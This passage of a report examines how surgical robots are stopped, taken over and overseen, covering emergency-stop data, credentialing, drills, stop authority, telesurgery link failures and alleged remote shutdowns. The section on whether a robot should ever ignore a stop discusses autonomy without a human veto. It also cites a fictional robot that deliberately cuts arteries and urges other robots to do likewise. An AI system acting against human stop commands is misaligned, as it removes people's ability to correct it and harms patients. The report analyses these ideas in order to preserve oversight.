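Even when a report mentions an emergency control, its use is hard to interpret. During one stomach operation, a da Vinci 5 did not recover from a power cut, and the team tried restarts, circuit-breaker resets and the emergency power-off before finishing by ordinary keyhole surgery. They used the emergency power-off to try to fix a robot that had already stopped, but a simple count of presses would not distinguish this from a surgeon halting an arm that was about to cut an artery.

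Stops by the robot are better documented, though still incompletely. Besides halting on faults, a da Vinci may stop if someone operates it unsafely, according to Intuitive (2025). The company also states that it cannot shut down a da Vinci remotely during an operation. Intuitive's 2022 records show how many operations had a fault message, but the published summary does not break these down by cause or report what staff pressed in response.

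| Event | Who starts it | Best public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fault message | The robot | 2.45% of da Vinci X and Xi operations in 2022 |
| Halt that interrupts surgery | The robot | 3.4% of 295 Senhance operations |
| Restart after a system error | A person | 231 MAUDE reports from 2000 to 2013 |
| Conversion | A person | 0.05% of da Vinci X and Xi operations in 2022 |
| Emergency stop | A person | None |
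| Takeover from autonomous motion | A person | None |
| Stop pressed by mistake | A person | None |

In their review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) still rely mainly on the 2000–2013 data for rates of adverse events. They found no source that directly measures complications per hour of robotic surgery, so they estimated the hours from typical operating times. They call for dedicated registries of adverse events.

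### What an override log should record

Data recorded by the robot could fill much of this gap. Intuitive Surgical has gathered fault messages from 1.8 million operations in a single year, so collecting data on this scale is possible. A useful log would record every stop, takeover and safety bypass, including those that caused no trouble.

| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The button, pedal or program that gave the command | Whether a person or the robot started the stop |
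| The task, the tool's speed and who was controlling it | Whether this was a takeover from autonomous motion |
| Any alarm or limit active at the time | Whether a person was responding to a warning or overruling one |
| When the arm, the cutter and the current each stopped | Stops that failed or came late |
| The arm's position and grip until work resumed | Whether the arm sagged or the jaws loosened |
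| Who resumed the work, how and after how long | Whether the team understood the fault before continuing |
| The team's reason for the command | Mistaken presses, troubleshooting and real emergencies |

The robot can record everything in the table except the reason, which staff could choose from a short list after the operation. The reason affects what the hospital should do next. Suppose a hospital logs 40 emergency stops in 1,000 operations. If staff made 35 of them before opening an instrument's jaws by hand, as Intuitive Surgical instructs them to, the robot may be working well, but if they made 35 because an arm was moving towards the wrong tissue, the hospital should stop using it. Staff would also need to trust that nobody will punish them for pressing the button unnecessarily, or they may hesitate in an emergency.

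The log should include commands that had no effect, such as a press on a button that was not yet working. It should also record the total number of operations and the hours of autonomous motion, because ten takeovers would be worrying in 20 hours of autonomous cutting but much less so in 2,000.

Finally, the log has to survive the failure it records. After one hospital power cut, a da Vinci 5 came back on with an error and its system logs were unavailable. The team had to undock the robot and finish by keyhole surgery. A separate recorder with its own battery would have preserved the last few seconds before the power failed. If it also recorded the pedal and the generator's output, its data could settle disputes like the one over whether the current continued after the surgeon released the pedal.

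## What do training and credentialing show about readiness to take over?

After someone stops a surgical robot, the surgeon may have to finish the task by hand while the nurses clear its arms away from the patient. Hospitals formally check that a surgeon is qualified to perform robotic operations independently, a process called credentialing, and then grant privileges for particular procedures. The FDA's draft guidance also covers training, but the hospital decides whether each surgeon may operate with a robot.

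In *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery*, Harris, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found no universally accepted credentialing standard. They consider it a potential conflict of interest that the manufacturer's own certificate still dominates early training in many hospitals.

### How hospitals credential surgeons

Surgeons usually begin with online lessons and a simulator, then practise on models or animal tissue, and finally operate on patients under an experienced surgeon, called a proctor. The course described in *Pan-European Training Program for Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy (LEARNBOT)* requires more than 95% on 22 of its 26 simulator exercises, and surgeons send in a photo as proof.

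The table compares four policies. The first two rows follow the summary by Keenan and colleagues, and the others come from *Proficiency in Robotic Cardiac Surgery* and *Implementation of robotic surgery in Dubai*. The last column is a judgement about where emergency skills might come up.

| Policy | Main requirements | Where emergency skills might come up |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons | At least three to five proctored operations, then 20–24 operations a year | Only if an emergency happens to occur |
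| European Society of Coloproctology | Simulator, laboratory practice, proctored operations and a formal assessment | On the simulator or in the assessment |
| Brazilian College of Surgeons | At least 20 hours of simulation, 10 operations as the assistant and 10 supervised at the console, then a tutor's evaluation | While assisting at the bedside, or in the evaluation |
| American Hospital Dubai | Privileges in keyhole surgery, online modules for the da Vinci, simulator, a hands-on course and proctored operations | In the modules or the course |

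None of these requirements specifies a separate test of stopping the robot, recovering from a fault, undocking or converting. A proctor might cover all four, but a surgeon could meet every requirement without ever pressing the emergency stop.

Some guidelines address readiness to take over more directly. *Robotic surgery governance structures* compares three guidelines. One focuses on the surgeon, and another also calls for practical training of the whole surgical team. Keenan and colleagues report that a guide from the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland deals specifically with emergency scenarios and preparedness. They also recommend mandatory conversion drills at regular intervals.

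No published study appears to link surgeons' credentials to how often or how well they stop a robot, take over from it or bypass its safety limits. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* reports no data linking credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. Its recommendation to train on each robot is based only on expert opinion.

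The closest thing to a test of readiness is an Ohio study, *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019), in which 21 gynaecologists faced a simulated haemorrhage on a da Vinci Si. All had completed the da Vinci's online modules, and the senior doctors already held robotic privileges. On their first attempt, they performed a median of four of the seven critical actions. This suggests that the modules leave gaps, but because the group included residents, the result does not show how the privileged surgeons performed as a separate group.

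### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

A hospital can only test for dangers it knows about. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer must warn the hospital of them or only the surgeon.

Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot in 2008. It was his surgeon's first operation with the robot without a proctor. Intuitive Surgical had advised surgeons against operating on obese patients early in their experience, and Taylor was obese. The surgeon had to convert to open surgery, and Taylor suffered serious complications, including a rectal tear.

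Intuitive Surgical argued that warning the surgeon was enough. This is the usual rule for prescription drugs, where the doctor acts as an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient. A jury found for the company, but the trial judge had not told the jurors that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital. The Supreme Court held that the state's product liability law imposed this duty, and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the hospital itself needed to know the risks because it had bought the robot and was responsible for credentialing the surgeons who used it.

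The ruling's reasoning applies well to overrides. If pressing a stop button leaves the cutting current on, the surgeon at the console needs to know, and so do the nurse who may press it and the hospital that trains the nurse. However, the ruling binds only courts in Washington State, and the state's Supreme Court did not decide that Intuitive Surgical's warnings were inadequate or tell hospitals how to credential anyone.

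### Undocking and conversion drills

AUANews, the American Urological Association's newspaper, points out that real emergencies are too rare to teach these skills. At the 1.1% rate in the US lung surgery data, a surgeon who performs 24 operations a year, near the top of the minimum range for urologists, would face an emergency conversion about once every four years. Yearly minimums therefore do little to maintain emergency skills, and hospitals have to rely on simulation.

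Most simulation studies report large improvements. After training, the gynaecologists in Ohio took an average of 89 seconds from recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen, down from 139. They still completed only five of the seven critical actions. Actors played the rest of the team and followed the surgeon's orders, so the exercise tested the surgeon's leadership more than real teamwork.

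In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) tested six complete teams in Dresden, each with two surgeons, two surgical nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthesia nurse. Three teams used a da Vinci Xi and three a Hugo. A manikin's heart stopped a few minutes into the operation, and the team had to get the robot out of the way and start chest compressions. The teams repeated the exercise on the same day after a debriefing, and again without warning three to five months later.

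Over three rounds of the drill, the average time to the first chest compression fell from 58 to 47 to 32 seconds. Undocking did not get faster, taking 30, 30 and 33 seconds, but the teams started it sooner and wasted less time afterwards. They also got better at simple tasks such as turning on the lights, which two of the six teams did in the first round and all six did in the last. This suggests that a drill mainly teaches people to recognise the emergency and tell each other about it.

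Undocking took 41 seconds on the Hugo and 21 seconds on the da Vinci, yet chest compressions began at about the same time. In five of the nine Hugo simulations, someone started compressions once the instruments were out, while up to two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues are wary of recommending this, because a team in a hurry could start compressions with an instrument still inside the patient.

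In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, the Massachusetts study that used a bleeding pig heart-and-lung model, trained teams took longer than untrained teams to remove the instruments (an average of 243 versus 161 seconds) but completed more of the 25 critical steps (99% versus 90%). One surgeon led both untrained teams, so some of the difference may be due to that surgeon rather than the training.

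However, errors can slow a conversion. Zattoni, Guttilla and colleagues (2015), in *The value of open conversion simulations during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, found that by the last simulation, teams converted without errors and in 55% less time than at first. According to *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, the slower conversions in that series of 20 had more errors, and the most common error was performing steps out of order. Trainers should therefore score the steps as well as the time.

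How long the improvement lasts is less certain. In *Development of a high fidelity, multidisciplinary, crisis simulation model for robotic surgical teams*, Patki, Nathan and colleagues (2023) retested the same team after six months, the longest follow-up in the table, and found that it had kept its gains.

| Study | Who took part | Before training | After training | Latest retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
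| Ballas and colleagues | 21 surgeons, with actors as the team | 139 seconds to open surgery | 89 seconds | The 89 seconds was measured at four weeks |
| Patki and colleagues | A robotic surgery team | 86 seconds to undock | 25 seconds | Gains held at six months |
| Hübler and colleagues | Six teams of six | 58 seconds to chest compressions | 47 seconds | 32 seconds at three to five months |
| *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* | Six teams of six | 90% of critical steps | 99%, in different teams | None |
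| Zattoni and colleagues | 20 simulations of conversion | Frequent errors | No errors, and 55% less time | None reported |

The Dresden result is encouraging because the hospital reshuffled its teams before the last round, as happens in ordinary work. But the staff had also been using the robots in the meantime. These studies offer some support for drills every six months, but none for longer gaps. In *Correction: Procedural robotic surgery training*, a survey of UK surgical trainees, about 80% agreed that credentials should include reassessment, and 88% favoured a five-year interval. Five years may be reasonable for general robotic skill, but it seems much too long for emergencies.

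### What teams should rehearse

Drills also require an agreed procedure. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked 52 experts in 10 countries to agree on one. Although 35 of the experts had been through at least one emergency undocking, only 28 worked in units with a formal protocol.

The panel agreed on 37 statements. All 40 who voted on the question said that a robotic arm controlling a bleed should stay in place until the team can control the bleeding another way, with a keyhole instrument or through an open incision. This partly settles the disagreement among chest surgeons about handing over the pressure on a bleed. Of 42 who voted on uncontrolled bleeding, 41 said that bedside staff should wait for the console surgeon's explicit instruction before removing instruments.

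All 42 also agreed that a suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it before the surgeon has scrubbed. This is possible only if the assistant present has that training, whatever the surgeon's credentials. Most of the senior surgeons in the Ohio study said afterwards that they would have ordered the incision sooner if their assistant had been a resident.

Nobody has tested the 37 statements in use, and the panel did not vote on the order of the steps. The panel also included no scrub or circulating nurses, even though circulating staff are responsible for moving the robot under the statements.

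### Nursing staff in Rio de Janeiro

For *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da Vinci XI*, Meneses, Ramos and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 registered nurses and 14 licensed practical nurses at a Brazilian university hospital. All had completed Intuitive Surgical's training and had at least six months' experience with robotic surgery.

Seven of the 25 participants in a study by Meneses and colleagues had been through an emergency in which they had to remove the instruments. Four of them attributed it to a power failure, overheating or a robot that stopped responding. Meneses and colleagues report that staff managed these emergencies largely without a formal protocol. One nurse described undocking the robot after a power failure. It had restarted, but she warned the surgeon that it might be unstable, and he chose open surgery. Her understanding of the fault therefore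 mattered to the decision, but hospitals' robotic credentials are mainly for surgeons.

The study doesn't show how often such emergencies happen. Seven people in one hospital may have been describing some of the same operations, and the researchers did not check their accounts against records. The staff's views on training are also only impressions. On average, they thought it took about 16 procedures to understand the robot and 13.5 weeks to work with it safely. However, the most common answer for how many procedures it took to understand the robot was five.

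Formal testing of bedside staff has some support. In a survey for *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool for the accreditation of robotic setup and docking*, all 54 respondents said bedside assistants need to be competent at setting up and docking the robot, and 49 said the same of surgeons. A similar test for undocking would be at least as useful.

### When supervisors take over from trainees

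Surgeons already supervise someone else's cutting when they teach. On a dual-console robot, the trainee operates from one console while the supervisor sits at another and can take control at any point. *Teaching landscape of robotic anatomic lung resection* found that 555 of 868 US surgeons who performed these operations with a da Vinci had used a dual console at least once.

*Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies. In one, covering 126 robotic hysterectomies, the odds of more than one takeover during an operation were 3.5 times as high with two consoles as with one. Complications did not differ significantly. Trainees also spent about 26 minutes longer at the controls with two consoles, probably because supervisors let trainees do more when they can easily step in. Frequent takeovers may therefore reflect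 good supervision rather than dangerous trainees.

The review does not give a typical number of takeovers per operation or sort them by reason. Supervisors probably step in to prevent an injury, demonstrate a technique or save time. Hard steps are the obvious times to take over, and in a study of seven hysterectomies, residents had most trouble finding the ureter and tying knots. In another study, trainees completed more than three-quarters of the steps in only 39 of 126 prostate operations, but the supervisor may have planned from the start to do the other steps.

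In an experiment on animals, Japanese surgeons switched control between two consoles in about 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. These are the closest surgical figures to a takeover time, though they describe a switch between two people rather than a response to a machine's error. Even in that time, the kidney robot's needle could cross nearly its whole margin, so stopping the robot before taking over would be safer.

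In a retrospective study of 381 prostate operations, the rate of complications during surgery was 8.6% with one console and 1.5% with two. The surgeons did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so differences other than the second console may explain much of this gap.

Supervisors of trainee surgeons and of autonomous robots both have to watch the operation, decide when it has gone wrong and continue from an unfamiliar position. But a trainee can say "I'm not sure about this", slow down or follow a spoken correction, so the supervisor can often fix a problem without taking over. An experienced teacher also knows the mistakes that trainees tend to make, while a robot may make a mistake that no trainee would, and may make it without pausing. Supervisors may also watch a beginner more warily than a robot that has worked well a hundred times.

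How often surgeons take over from trainees is therefore a poor guide to how often they will take over from robots. The training given to supervisors is more applicable to robots. Rahul and colleagues report that instructors need specific teaching in when to take over, because this is a different skill from ordinary surgical supervision. A hospital with an autonomous robot could teach surgeons this skill by having a simulator make errors, some obvious and some subtle, and recording when the surgeon steps in.

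### Surgeons who mostly supervise

If robots do more of the cutting, surgeons may lose the manual skill they need when the robot fails. Takeovers would also tend to come at the hardest moments, when surgeons are most out of practice.

Surgical skills fade without use. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which 38 people with no surgical experience learned two basic keyhole tasks. The skills of those who stopped practising had declined after three months and declined further by six months, while those who kept practising held their level. In another experiment, the skills of 10 first-year residents deteriorated from the fourth month.

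*Objective measurement of retention of laparoscopic skills* found that beginners' skills had declined after four months but were still better than before training. A surgeon with 20 years' experience may forget much more slowly. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found little evidence on senior doctors, and few of its studies were designed mainly to measure how skills fade.

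According to one report in the dual-console review, surgeons keep up their own skills while supervising trainees. This is an opinion from a single training programme. Those surgeons could also take the controls whenever they liked, whereas a surgeon who watches a robot mill bone gets no such practice.

No study appears to have measured whether surgeons who supervise semi-autonomous robots become worse at taking over. The risk is probably small for now, because surgeons still do most of each operation themselves. It would grow if a robot like SRT-H, which removed gallbladders in the laboratory, came to perform most of a hospital's routine operations.

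Credentialing policies differ on how much manual skill a robotic surgeon needs. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* includes at least 20 open and keyhole operations in the previous 12 months among the general requirements. The European coloproctology guideline considers earlier keyhole experience unnecessary for learning robotic surgery. In the two studies it pooled, surgeons with that experience converted 9 of 646 operations (1.4%) and those without it converted 2 of 46 (4.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

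A surgeon may well learn to use the console without having done keyhole surgery, but will need that skill if the robot fails and the team converts to keyhole surgery. For a robot that cuts by itself, an annual minimum of 20 supervised operations would show even less about readiness to take over, since the surgeon might not have made a single cut. Hospitals should set separate minimums for operations a surgeon performs by hand and those the surgeon only supervises.

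## Who should be able to stop the robot, and what can go wrong if anyone can?

Hospitals credential the surgeon, but someone else may notice trouble first. A nurse may see a robot arm pressing on the patient's face while the surgeon is looking at the prostate. Designers have to decide which people and programs get stop authority, the power to halt the robot, and which kinds of stop each can trigger.

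### What each holder can see

| Who might hold stop authority | What they may notice before anyone else | What an ill-timed stop by them could do |
|---|---|---|
| Console surgeon | The instrument tip cutting the wrong tissue | Freeze an arm that is pressing on something outside the camera's view |
| Bedside assistant | Arms colliding, a loose cable, a colleague's trapped hand | Freeze the instruments just as the surgeon is closing them on a bleeding vessel |
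| Anaesthetist | Falling blood pressure, an abnormal heart rhythm, a patient about to move | Interrupt a vessel seal and worsen the bleeding that prompted the stop |
| Remote surgeon | A worsening link, or an error that only a specialist would recognise | Arrive late, after the local team has started to correct the problem |
| Monitoring software | A joint in the wrong position, or two arms getting too close | Halt a correct movement because of a bad sensor, perhaps repeatedly |
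| Manufacturer | A fault that affects many robots | Halt an operation that nobody at the company can see |

The surgeon has the best view of the instrument tip but a poor view of almost everything else. Software can react within milliseconds, but it may not detect whether closed jaws are holding an artery or nothing.

In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) expect the surgeon, the support staff and the robot to increasingly share oversight as robots become more autonomous. The manufacturer also shares in this oversight through the robot. The researchers expect support staff to remain essential, for instance to position the patient. If so, it would be odd for only the surgeon to have a stop button.

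### The case for letting anyone stop the robot

Relaying a warning takes time. In the earlier example, the kidney robot's supervisor stopped the needle after 3.7 mm. Suppose a nurse notices the error instead and has to tell the supervisor, which adds two seconds. The needle travels another 4 mm, for a total of 7.7 mm, and enters the tumour. With her own button, the nurse could have stopped it within the 6 mm margin.

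Junior staff may also hesitate to interrupt a surgeon. A button that everyone has permission to press makes this easier.

### The case for limits

More buttons mean more accidental presses. If each of six people stopped the robot by mistake once in 200 operations, about 3% of operations would have a mistaken stop. That may be tolerable if each stop delays the operation by only a few seconds. It would be much worse if each stop cut the power and forced the team to restart the robot.

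People who cannot see the tip may also stop the robot for a good reason but at a bad moment. An anaesthetist who sees the blood pressure fall might halt the robot while the surgeon is using it to control the bleeding. Two people may give conflicting commands. For example, a nurse might stop an arm to free her hand, and the surgeon, who cannot see the hand, might command the arm to continue.

These are good reasons to limit what a stop does, but weaker reasons to limit who can press the button, because the harm from a mistaken press depends mostly on what happens next.

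### A hold for everyone

A compromise is to let anyone trigger a brief hold, but let only some people cut the power, take over or resume. During the hold, which would be a protective stop, the arms would stay powered and in place with their grips unchanged, and the cutting current would switch off unless the robot was sealing a vessel.

| Command | Who should be able to give it |
|---|---|
| Hold | Anyone in the room, the remote surgeon and the monitoring software |
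| Cut power to the arms | Bedside staff who know which arms may sag, or anyone if the hold fails |
| Take over | A surgeon who can finish the task and has the instruments to do so |
| Resume autonomous motion | The operating surgeon, once the bedside team confirms that it is safe |

This answers most of the objections, because the first person to notice a problem can act on it, and leaning on the button by accident cannot make an arm drop onto the bowel.

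The hold button has two weaknesses. First, it may also freeze instruments that the surgeon is moving by hand. Even five seconds matter if an artery is spurting, so the surgeon must be able to clear a mistaken hold from the console with one deliberate action. This creates the second weakness, because the surgeon could also clear a hold that a nurse triggered to free her hand. One solution would be to keep the hold in place for as long as somebody is pressing the button. The console should show which button is pressed, in case equipment is leaning on it.

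A hold may also fail. If an arm keeps moving, or a staff member is getting an electric shock, whoever is nearest has to be able to cut the power. Requiring a password would be dangerous, and on an emergency stop it would be hard to reconcile with the machinery rules that the stop must always be available. Hospitals should instead restrict power cuts through training and clear labels, and manufacturers can cover the button to prevent accidental presses.

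### Which command wins?

ISO 13850 gives an emergency stop priority over every other function, and it makes sense to let a command to hold still override a command to move as well. But that rule doesn't resolve a conflict between two kinds of stop. If the software withdraws an instrument after a fault but the surgeon wants it to stay on a bleeding vessel, the robot should hold first, because a withdrawal is harder to undo. The surgeon can then look at the tip and decide whether to withdraw it.

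Takeovers need a different rule, because two people cannot safely steer the same instrument. The robot should accept movement commands from one person at a time and show everyone who that is. If a surgeon beside the patient and a remote surgeon both claim control, the local surgeon should have priority, because only the local surgeon can still reach the patient if the robot fails.

Some conflicts are medical, and no priority rule in the software can resolve them. If a patient's heart stops while the robot is pressing on a torn artery, the anaesthetist needs the arms out of the way for chest compressions, but the surgeon needs one of them to stay in place. The team has to decide aloud which danger is greater.

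### Five remote operations in Brazil

In telesurgery, the surgeon controls the robot from another site, so hospitals have to agree in advance who will take over. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations in São Paulo between 24 February and 3 March 2026. The remote surgeon operated from about 5 km away, using a Toumai robot made by the Chinese company MicroPort. A second surgeon at the bedside could finish the operation alone.

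Near the end of the first operation, a prostate removal, a cable at the patient's hospital disconnected. The console lost contact with the robot, although the network between the two sites was still working. The bedside surgeon took control and completed the last ten minutes or so without complications. The remote surgeon completed the other four operations. During one of them, the patient's hospital briefly lost power, but a backup supply kept the robot and the network running.

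The takeover is encouraging, but it happened only once, late in an operation that the team had chosen partly because it was not highly complex. Artifon and colleagues do not report how long the handover took. Five operations are also too few to show how often teams will need a takeover, since the true rate could be below 1% or as high as about 70%. MicroPort supplied the robot and instruments free, and the teams were evaluating their own programme, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased the results.

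After one operation in the study, to remove a growth from behind the throat, the bedside surgeon answered "Depends" when asked whether this way of operating was safe for the patient. The surgeon was concerned that the hospital lacked adequate equipment for head and neck surgery. A surgeon who has the authority to take over can do little without the right instruments.

The protocol left the decision to hand over mainly to the remote surgeon's judgement and set no numerical limit on delay. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, however, gives a limit of 200 milliseconds for two chest operations between the same sites. These may be the two chest operations in the five-case series, in which case the two accounts of the protocol differ. The limit made no practical difference because the delay stayed well below it in both operations. The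 delay across the series was about 12 milliseconds.

At 20 mm per second, an instrument travels 4 mm in 200 milliseconds, so a remote surgeon's stop could arrive too late even on a link that meets the delay limit. A limit is still useful because software can apply it while the surgeon concentrates on the tissue. The surgeon should remain free to hand over control before the delay reaches it.

### When the link fails

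A robot that a surgeon steers remotely has no instructions to follow when commands stop arriving, so it mainly needs to stay still. An autonomous robot with a remote supervisor is more dangerous, because it could keep cutting when the supervisor can no longer stop it. Its software should require a regular signal from the supervisor's console and hold the robot still if that signal stops.

The robot should check for this signal itself. In São Paulo, a monitor that watched only the network between the sites would have shown a working connection while the surgeon had no control.

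A sensible sequence after losing the link would be:

1. The robot goes into a hold and sounds an alarm at both sites.
2. The two teams speak over a separate line, because the failure may have cut off their usual one.
3. The local surgeon takes over, or waits for a repair if the patient can safely wait.
4. If the link returns, the robot discards any commands from the interruption and stays still until the local surgeon hands back control.

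The last step matters because the tissue may have moved in the meantime. If the link kept dropping out, control could also pass back and forth between two surgeons. The São Paulo protocol allowed the remote surgeon to stay at the console and resume if the team fixed the problem, which seems reasonable as long as the local surgeon agrees.

The faster the robot moves, the sooner it should treat silence as a failure. During a wait of 0.2 seconds, an autonomous arm moving at 20 mm per second would travel 4 mm, but the kidney robot's needle would travel only 0.4 mm. A shorter wait causes more false alarms, but these matter less if each one triggers only a hold.

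Professional guidance covers much of the preparation. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* requires teams to confirm a means of emergency communication, such as mobile phones, before the operation, and requires both sites to have engineers who know the robot. *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* calls for a shared emergency manual with criteria for suspending remote surgery and for converting. The society's earlier *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery 2022* requires that patients be told, before they consent, that the local team can safely continue if communication between the robots fails. A hospital can honestly promise this only if a surgeon like the one in São Paulo is standing by.

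### Misuse by outsiders

In 2015, security researchers showed that outsiders could block the use of a research surgical robot by misusing its stop function. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues warn more generally that security flaws may let unauthorised people control a robot remotely and harm patients.

Anyone in the room should therefore be able to stop the robot, and so should a remote surgeon whose identity the system has verified. Staff in the room should never have to prove who they are before pressing the stop button. If they suspect interference, the safest response is to disconnect the robot from the network and finish the operation locally, much as they would if the link failed.

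### Can the manufacturer stop a robot?

Manufacturers sometimes have good reason to stop hospitals from using a robot. According to an FDA recall notice, Intuitive Surgical introduced a test in 2022 to find failing ball screws in its instrument arms. It later learned that technicians could not tell from the test whether a part had passed, and it instructed hospitals to stop using the affected robots immediately. The surgical team could not have known about such a fault. But hospital staff carry out a written instruction themselves, so they can deal safely with any operation already under way.

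A remote shutdown would remove that protection. Franciscan Alliance (2021), an Indiana hospital group, and a public hospital operator in Washington State filed an antitrust complaint against Intuitive Surgical, alleging that something similar happened at Hillcrest, two hospitals in Oklahoma. Hillcrest was using an outside company, Restore Robotics, for repairs. The complaint alleges that an Intuitive engineer claimed to be able to monitor the robot remotely and threatened to shut down Hillcrest's robots if it signed a service contract with Restore. It also alleges that a robot stopped working during an operation soon afterwards and the surgeon had to convert to open surgery. Hillcrest then disconnected the robot's data cable.

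The complaint describes the threat and the failure together but does not directly state that Intuitive caused the failure. Axios' *Hospitals are taking on a surgical robot "monopoly"* (2021) reported a hospital's stronger claim that the company had "remotely shut down" the robot. Intuitive responded that month that it cannot do this during an operation.

The courts do not seem to have settled the matter. Chhabria (2022), the federal judge in the case, refused to dismiss it, but at that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit* reports that Intuitive later disclosed a $450 million settlement with the hospitals in a quarterly earnings report, subject to court approval. A settlement does not establish why the robot stopped. No confirmed case of a manufacturer remotely disabling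 a surgical robot during an operation appears to be public.

The complaint also alleges that Restore repaired an arm on another Hillcrest robot for $3,975 but could not investigate two remaining error codes without Intuitive's software. If only the manufacturer can clear a fault, it can keep a robot out of use without sending a stop command. There may be safety reasons for such a lock, but it should take effect only between operations. During an operation, the manufacturer should only be able to advise the team.

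### Should a robot ever ignore a stop?

In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) question whether somebody in the room should be able to halt the robot in every emergency, as has been assumed so far.

Ficuciello and colleagues start from the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. A person who approves whatever the machine proposes, without enough time or information to judge it, does not have meaningful control. They conclude that, for most surgical robots, surgeons need that time and information, along with the power to override the robot.

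But a doctor also has a duty to do what benefits the patient, and sometimes the patient cannot wait for a person to decide. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a fast robot might begin its plan by default, giving the surgeon a short time to veto it. They then ask whether some emergencies justify removing even the veto. The case they consider is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. A robot might be able to stabilise the patient from inside the vessel faster than a surgeon could.

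They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels 3 and 4 on the autonomy scale. It would cover only limited tasks, never a whole operation, and hospitals might grant it after comparing the robot's performance with surgeons'. They present it as speculative, and no robot had it when they wrote.

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, argue the opposite on the precautionary principle, that the surgeon must be able to override or stop the robot at all times, although they do not address the aneurysm case. One of their fictional examples is a networked robot that deliberately cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair and encourages other robots to do the same. The example is far-fetched, but their conclusion does not depend on it, because a robot that mistakes a healthy vessel for a bleeding one would be reason enough to want a stop.

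Speed justifies letting the robot start without permission, but does not by itself justify letting it ignore a stop command. A robot that starts at once and still obeys the stop button is just as fast as one that ignores it, unless somebody presses the button. The argument for removing people's ability to stop the robot therefore depends on how often they would stop it wrongly and how much harm that would do.

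In the experiment where surgeons judged suggested places to cut, they rejected 39% of the wrong suggestions and 23% of the correct ones. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot treats 100 bleeding aneurysms and makes the wrong move in five. If surgeons vetoed its moves with the same accuracy, they would stop about two of the five wrong moves and 22 of the 95 correct ones. The veto would then be worth keeping only if letting a wrong move continue did more than 11 times as much harm as stopping a correct one. If the robot were wrong only once in 100 cases, that threshold would be about 58 times.

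The argument for removing the veto is stronger than it first appears, and it gets stronger as robots improve. But real supervisors would probably stop far fewer correct moves, because nobody would ask them to judge each one. A mistaken stop also does little harm if the surgeon can clear it in a second or two, whereas blocking a healthy artery in the brain may cause a stroke. Designers should try to limit the harm from mistaken stops before they consider removing the veto.

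Removing the veto would also change who is responsible for harm. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that a surgeon may be to blame for harm that more careful supervision would have prevented. That cannot apply to a surgeon whose commands would not have stopped the robot, so responsibility would have to shift to whoever designed or approved the mode without a veto. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose standard "Robo-Terms", modelled on the rules that divide responsibility between buyers and sellers in international trade. These terms could specify who is responsible for each phase of the operation, including any phase in which nobody can stop the robot. In the EU, a manufacturer would also have to reconcile that phase with the AI Act's requirement that people be able to interrupt the system.

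## Should the number of overrides be limited?

If everyone in the room can stop the robot, a designer may want a rate limit, which caps how many times a command can take effect in a given period. Whether the limit is sensible depends mostly on what happens to the patient when it blocks a command.

| Command | If the robot refuses it |
|---|---|
| Stop | The robot carries on with a movement that somebody wanted to halt |
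| Takeover | The robot keeps the task, or stands still with nobody operating |
| Resumption | The robot stays stopped, and the team finishes by hand or converts |
| Safety bypass | The robot stays halted or within its limit until the team deals with the cause |

### Capping stops

The strongest objection to capping stops is that the cap could block a stop that is needed. Suppose surgeons have good reason to stop a robot once in every two operations on average, and the robot accepts three stops per operation. If the reasons arose independently, about 18 operations in 10,000 would include a fourth justified stop, which the robot would ignore. The real number would probably be higher, because problems cluster. A bad image or stretched tissue can cause several errors in the same patient, so surgeons would reach the cap in operations that were already going badly.

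A cap on overrides would save little time. Five unnecessary holds of five seconds each delay an operation by only 25 seconds, but if the cap blocked a necessary hold, the kidney robot's needle could cross its whole margin in three seconds. The machinery rule that an emergency stop must always be available also rules out a cap.

Software can halt a robot far more often than people do, for instance if a faulty sensor trips every minute. But capping the software's stops is risky too. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot controlled by a learned program removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. In the fourth, software that monitors the arm's joint limits halted the arm at the handover to the learned program, before any of that program's commands reached tissue. If the software had already used up its allowed stops, the arm would have continued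 with its cutting current armed. It's better to let the team switch off a single sensor they know is faulty, though this is a safety bypass and needs its own controls.

### Spacing out takeovers and resumptions

Capping takeovers has the same drawback as capping stops, since a surgeon who wants control usually has a reason. Limiting how quickly control passes back and forth is easier to justify. Two controllers that each work well alone can make a robot unstable if they alternate too fast, because each handover can add an error that the next controller has no time to remove.

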